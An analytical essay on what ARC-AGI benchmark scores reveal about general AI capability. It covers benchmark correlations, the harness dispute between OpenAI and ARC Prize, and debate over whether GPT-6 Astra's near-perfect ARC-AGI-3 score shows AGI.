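Zhu measured this effect on Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard. Release date explained about half the variation in the first factor. Zhu then subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero.

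Adjusting for models' release dates can also remove part of what the benchmarks should measure. Newer models are better partly because developers have found better methods, and if those methods improve reasoning in general, they would raise scores on many benchmarks together. But for anyone choosing between two current models, the relevant correlation is the one that remains after the adjustment.

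Zhu also tested prediction by hiding one benchmark and estimating its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this only to 81%, and some of the more flexible prediction methods did worse with the extra factors. So when a model's other scores are known, an ARC-AGI score may add little to a forecast of how well it will do such work. It could add more than Zhu's factors did, because none of the 12 benchmarks resembles an abstraction puzzle. Repeating the test with ARC-AGI included could show whether it improves the predictions.

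### Floors, ceilings and a handful of companies

Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about how models differ. On the version 1 curve above, a rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to about 0.03 units of capability, or less than three weeks of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found for leading models. A rise from 2% to 5% corresponds to about 0.23 units, or five months. On a test of 100 puzzles, each rise is only three more puzzles solved, so a little luck near either end of the scale can look like months of progress.

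ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* shows how a single model's scores bunch together near the top of the scale. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the model's score by only 5 points on version 1, from 84.0% to 89.0%, but by 15 points on version 2, from 46.0% to 61.4%. At launch, version 3's scores were too low to distinguish reliably between models that already differed widely in how much useful work they did.

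The models are also less independent of one another than the people in a psychologist's sample. Krakauer's full set of 39 models comes mainly from six companies, which train on overlapping text and copy one another's methods. A leaderboard may also list one model several times at different reasoning settings. A correlation across 100 entries may therefore reflect a few companies' decisions about what to work on.

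Epoch AI's principal component analysis showed the effect of one of those decisions. After general capability, the second-largest component separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. A colleague of the analyst recognised the first group as Claude models, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

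Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all the abilities at once. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation and thinks companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

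The two worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores, but an ARC-AGI score would mean something different in each. In a deep world, a model that solves unfamiliar puzzles should also cope with a kind of work nobody trained it for, whereas in a contingent world, its puzzle score predicts only the other scores its developer has spent money to improve. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that has not leaked into their training data, and checking whether the results track general capability. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they can't see its training data.

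Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies had raised their scores by targeting particular tests. They compared benchmarks that leading AI companies had reported with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models appeared more capable on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, about two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers classed ARC-AGI as a reported benchmark, but this comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it did not include version 1.

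### Systems built for the puzzles

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* distinguishes general language models from Kaggle systems, which it describes as purpose-built for the competition. Among the Kaggle systems, ARC-AGI scores no longer track other abilities.

TRM, the 7-million-parameter network described earlier, scored 44.6% on version 1's public evaluation puzzles. On the curve for general models, that score would correspond to a capability of about 2.43, just below o4-mini. But TRM can't answer a question in English. If we add it to the five models with version 1 scores and rank it last in general capability, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.43. The other models took different puzzles, so TRM's score is not directly comparable with theirs, but its general capability is far below o4-mini's under any plausible correction to the score.

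The published correlations leave out specialised systems. Ho and colleagues avoided collecting data on models heavily optimised for one benchmark, and Epoch AI's minimum of four benchmarks excludes any program that can take only one. These choices are sensible for an index of general capability, but they mean the correlations apply only to models intended for general use. The correlations can't show that a system is general because it scores well on puzzles, since the researchers selected general-purpose models to begin with.

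A commercial model trained on many imitation puzzles would fall somewhere between the two groups. Its ARC-AGI score would be too high for its general capability, but comparing that score with its others would reveal the mismatch. An ARC-AGI score is therefore more informative alongside a model's other results than on its own.

### Did ARC-AGI signal reasoning models and coding agents?

ARC Prize claims more than a correlation between abstraction scores and wider capability. *ARC-AGI-3* says that version 1 of ARC-AGI was the only benchmark that could "precisely identify" the change when models first showed fluid reasoning. It adds that progress on version 2 confirmed the new reasoning ability, which made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex successful products. The paper describes signalling these advances as the "capstone achievement" of the first two versions.

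Version 1 was not an especially early sign of wider capability. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, it only tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public puzzles, but it ranked joint first on Krakauer's general score, which is based on five ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The score runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest.

| Model | Krakauer's general score | ARC-AGI-1 |
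|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 5% |
| o1-preview | 100 | 18% |

The clear signal on version 1 came three months later, when o3-preview scored 75.7%. By then, scores on other tests had already risen. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, Epoch AI puts o1-mini at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. OpenAI had released both models before ARC Prize announced o3-preview's results. Epoch AI calculated these values after 2024, but the index draws on tests such as GPQA Diamond that were already in use.

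Other measures gave a similar signal. Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement on its index nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long people take to do them. Growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. The exact months are uncertain, and when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

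ARC Prize's claim is stronger if the emphasis is on "precisely." Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the general score rose by 28 points while the version 1 score barely changed. Ordinary benchmarks showed steady progress before and after reasoning training, whereas version 1 scores stayed low for ordinary chat models and then rose steeply. Version 1 was therefore unusually good at separating the two kinds of model, even though it wasn't the first benchmark to reveal the new kind. The separation was imperfect, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% without reasoning training.

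The claim about coding agents is weaker. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, a month before version 2 came out, and the leading models scored below 10% on version 2 that May. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and coding agents had become much more useful. But scores on many other benchmarks also rose over that period, and a single coincidence can't show that version 2 measured what made the agents useful.

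More direct evidence was also available from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems and came out in August 2024, seven months before version 2. Epoch AI's analysis found the strongest Claudiness, a profile that favours agentic tasks over vision and mathematics, in the October 2024 edition of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

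## Did GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score show general intelligence?

GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 results are the best test case so far for the dispute over ARC-AGI, because the score was nearly perfect and ARC Prize published enough detail for outsiders to check some of the explanations for it. The results show that a model can now work out short, unfamiliar games at least as well as most people. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, partly because Astra improved much less at some other kinds of work.

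### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both of its harnesses. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
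| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made these runs cheaper, because Astra then needed fewer moves and ARC Prize had to call the model less often.

The harnesses differ in what information Astra retains. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra selects and discards the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, in a form only OpenAI can read, and condenses long conversations.

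Suppose Astra infers on its fifth move that a key rotates a container, and rules out two theories about a coloured bar. With the Standard harness, it can use these conclusions on its fiftieth move only if it wrote them down, while the Provider Adapter still gives it access to the original reasoning, or at least a summary.

Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses in 167 of 330 possible cases (55 games at six effort levels), so it probably solved only about half of the 330 with the Standard harness. In the 167 cases, according to TNW, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

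### Why did Astra do so well with no reasoning effort?

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Astra played nearly as well without long deliberation as with it, so its score is hard to attribute to massive computation during the test. The high-compute run of o3-preview, by contrast, had made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

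One explanation is that memory saves a player from having to derive the rules again before each move. Another is that Astra learned most of what it needed in training. It may have become good at working out rules in general, or it may have practised on many similar games. Either kind of training would let Astra play the games with little reasoning, so the 96.7% score doesn't show which one OpenAI used. A run without reasoning effort on a completely different kind of game would be more informative.

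"None" may also be a misleading name, because a model with this setting can usually still write out some of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Provider Adapter would keep. If Astra did that, it was still reasoning, though less than it would have with reasoning turned on.

### The dispute over settings in July

ARC Prize began reporting two scores after it disagreed with OpenAI about the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and, by the company's account, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

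OpenAI blamed the official harness of the time, which discarded Sol's reasoning after each move and cut off old messages beyond 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids would fit. Sol therefore had to choose each move with a partial list of its earlier moves and no explanation of the plan behind them.

OpenAI's two settings fixed both problems and raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol finished all six levels of one game with these settings, although no leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness.

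OpenAI's 38.3% looked better than the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored, but Opus 5 had played the harder semi-private games. If the new settings had helped Sol equally on those, its score would have been:

```
38.3% × (7.8 ÷ 13.3) ≈ 22.5%
```

This is a rough estimate, but it puts Sol behind Opus 5.

The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these, which every user of a company's programming interface can turn on. But he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

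The Provider Adapter seems to be on the permitted side of this line because, unlike a harness written for particular games, it supplies no strategies for playing them. OpenAI says in a footnote to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the two settings do not specifically target the benchmark.

But Chollet's distinction covers only the software around a model, not what the model practised in training.

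### How much of the rise came from the harness?

Like many news reports, OpenAI's launch page makes a mismatched comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, although a footnote discloses Astra's settings. TNW's headline made the opposite mistake by attributing the score to a harness, not the model.

The better model and the change of harness both contributed to the total rise of 92 points, but the model contributed more. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol, and switching to the Provider Adapter added another 37. In that order, the better model accounts for about 60% of the rise. If the harness changes first, using the estimate of 22.5% for Sol on the Provider Adapter, the better model accounts for about 84%.

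The choice of harness also matters less for the comparison with people than the headlines suggested. If OpenAI's estimate is right and the average tester scores 48% on the easier public games, Astra's 62.7% is already above average human performance.

### Is memory part of the intelligence being measured?

A person playing an ARC-AGI game keeps their memories between moves, so it seems fair to let a model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI points out that it trains and sells its models with that reasoning available. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the relevant measure of what Astra can do in ordinary use.

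But remembering also requires judging what is worth remembering, and the Standard harness tests that judgment by making the model choose its own notes. A person with severe amnesia may be highly intelligent, but she will manage better if she learns to keep useful notes. Similarly, if Astra failed a level because it hadn't written down what a key did, it made a mistake that a good learner would try to avoid.

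The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's reasoning, so the model has less need to decide early on which details will matter later. This makes the test easier, but Astra still has to discover how the game works and what the goal is before it has anything useful to remember.

Simple storage is best treated as an aid, like paper in a maths exam, and deciding what to store as part of the ability being tested. On that view, the Standard score underestimates how well Astra can learn a game, because poor note-taking also lowers it. The Provider Adapter score is a better measure of learning within a game. Neither score is much evidence of whether Astra could manage its own memory over weeks of work, because a typical human attempt takes less than eight minutes.

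The Provider Adapter also makes the result harder to check. ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning, so it can't see whether Astra worked out the rules during the game or recognised them from training.

### How Astra played

In its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than people who solved the games. Because each level's score is capped, the 99.9% score leaves out most of this lead.

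The human testers' time limit and pay may explain some of Astra's lead, but Astra could not have used so few actions if it had been choosing them at random.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as a person, and efficiency can include cost as well as the number of moves. The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, if the total covers one run through the 55 games. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $5 for a ten-minute game. ARC Prize calculates in a footnote that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, but that comparison is unfair to Astra because a model's price covers much more than electricity.

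Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns by the experience it needs, not the money spent. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 processors. Outsiders don't know how many game-like tasks that run included, so they can't say how efficiently Astra learned to play by Chollet's measure.

Astra's notes are more direct evidence of what it understood. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into symbolic world models, meaning short descriptions of what is where and what each action does. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game. In the game s5i5, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". ARC Prize explains that Astra was recording the level, the direction of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and which controls performed which operations.

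These notes show clear progress since the spring, when ARC Prize found in replays that models often understood what a single action did but formed a false theory of the whole game. A written rule can also be checked against the game, so the notes are better evidence of understanding than a correct grid, which a solver can reach by a shortcut.

But ARC Prize has shown only a few examples, and nobody has tested whether Astra could use the rules in its notes when the game changes. ARC Prize could test this, for instance, by swapping two controls halfway through a level. A model that understood the game should revise one line of its notes and keep playing.

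The method also suits these games unusually well. Their rules never change at random, so a player who writes them down correctly can plan many moves ahead. Equally precise rules for how pupils will react to a lesson would soon prove wrong.

### Brockman, ARC Prize and Marcus

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra's launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman also said that people might look back on this model as the moment AGI arrived. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

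This was a personal opinion, not a formal announcement. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman avoided saying whether OpenAI had officially declared AGI, and said AGI was not a clearly defined, mathematically measurable threshold. Blick called this convenient because nobody can refute a feeling.

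Brockman's argument rested on more than ARC-AGI. According to Blick, Brockman pointed out that one system could now solve hard scientific problems and do ordinary office work, using the same software as people. For example, Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. Success in such different fields is better evidence of generality than any single benchmark, though it doesn't show how often the system fails.

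ARC Prize praised Astra but did not accept its score as proof of general intelligence. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. In ARC Prize's own post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, Kamradt called the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. But he also noted that ARC Prize had said when it launched version 3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and he did not claim that Astra was AGI.

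These statements are compatible, because matching humans on a set of games is much less than being able to learn any human skill. They also fit what Chollet said in the spring, in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress.

Gary Marcus was also impressed. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, and he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI could yet say. He complained that enthusiasts had received early access while skeptics had not, and described his own judgment as very tentative.

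Marcus may be claiming vindication too early. He has long favoured neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with components that manipulate symbols. Astra's notes show that it can write and use symbols, but an ordinary neural network might learn to do that without a built-in symbolic component. As he says, OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works.

### Does Astra meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI?

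OpenAI's charter sets a different standard from ARC Prize's. To meet it, a system has to do most kinds of paid work better than people and largely by itself. Franzen (2026) placed this standard beside Brockman's remark in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

Nobody is paid to play ARC-AGI-3, so the 99.9% score is only indirect evidence under this definition. It would matter if the ability to learn unfamiliar games also helped Astra do paid work. One check is whether Astra improved as much on other tests as on the games. The first row uses ARC Prize's scores with the Standard harness, and the other figures come from OpenAI's launch page.

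| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific tasks on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks with several steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

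Astra made large gains on the scientific and business tasks, small gains on computer use and professional tasks, and almost none on the general index. If the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from a much better ability to learn anything new, we would expect more even improvement across these tests. The uneven results are easier to explain if OpenAI improved several abilities by different amounts. However, some of the other tests may depend more on knowledge than on learning, so a better learner would gain less on them.

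None of these scores shows whether Astra outperforms people. OpenAI's GDPval test compares models with professionals on knowledge work, but EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the company published no GDPval result for Astra. Live Science reported that Astra ranked significantly lower than Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, but that ranking compares models only with one another.

OpenAI also provided little evidence on autonomy. It showed Astra formatting a contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court, but Fried noted that it was still unclear how well the model could do such work in practice without critical errors. A good demonstration shows that a model can complete a task at least once, but an employer who wanted to leave it unsupervised would also need to know how often it fails and whether it detects its failures.

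Astra has therefore not been shown to meet the charter's standard, though it hasn't clearly failed it. Even OpenAI's leaders seem to give the term AGI limited weight. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the launch.

### What has happened since the launch?

Some later criticism concerned how OpenAI reported its results. According to Live Science, a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed OpenAI's changing figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with slightly different settings to get the highest score.

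The ARC-AGI-3 change probably reflects OpenAI's stated practice of reporting the best score at any effort level, since the two numbers match ARC Prize's runs at maximum and high effort. Choosing the best of several runs slightly inflates a model's score, but a difference of 1.3 points doesn't affect any argument about AGI. The researchers had better reason to worry about Astra's reported hallucination rate, which OpenAI revised from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed back.

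Independent tests have produced mixed results. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found regressions in customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents, but also a fall in hallucinations, from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra at maximum effort. Despite this progress, Astra is still far less reliable than ARC Prize had once expected a system that solved its puzzles to be.

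Live Science presents the flat score on Artificial Analysis's general index as contradicting OpenAI's claims, although OpenAI had published the same result. The index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. In the edition OpenAI used, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 4.5 points. In the fifth edition, which Artificial Analysis had introduced by November, Astra scored 57, eight points ahead of Fable 5.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The flat score in September may therefore reflect the old edition's choice of tests as much as Astra's abilities.

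Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new edition with 59. It and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have also scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI's model is no longer the only one with a near-perfect score. Strands Agents even reported 99.95% for its own harness using the older Claude Opus 5.

These later models help in judging Astra because they show that a model can learn nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still do professional work that someone else has to correct. Tom's Hardware reports that Gemini 4 Carbon trails three other companies' models on knowledge work. On the professional tasks that Google DeepMind helped design, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 met only a little over half of the harder requirements.
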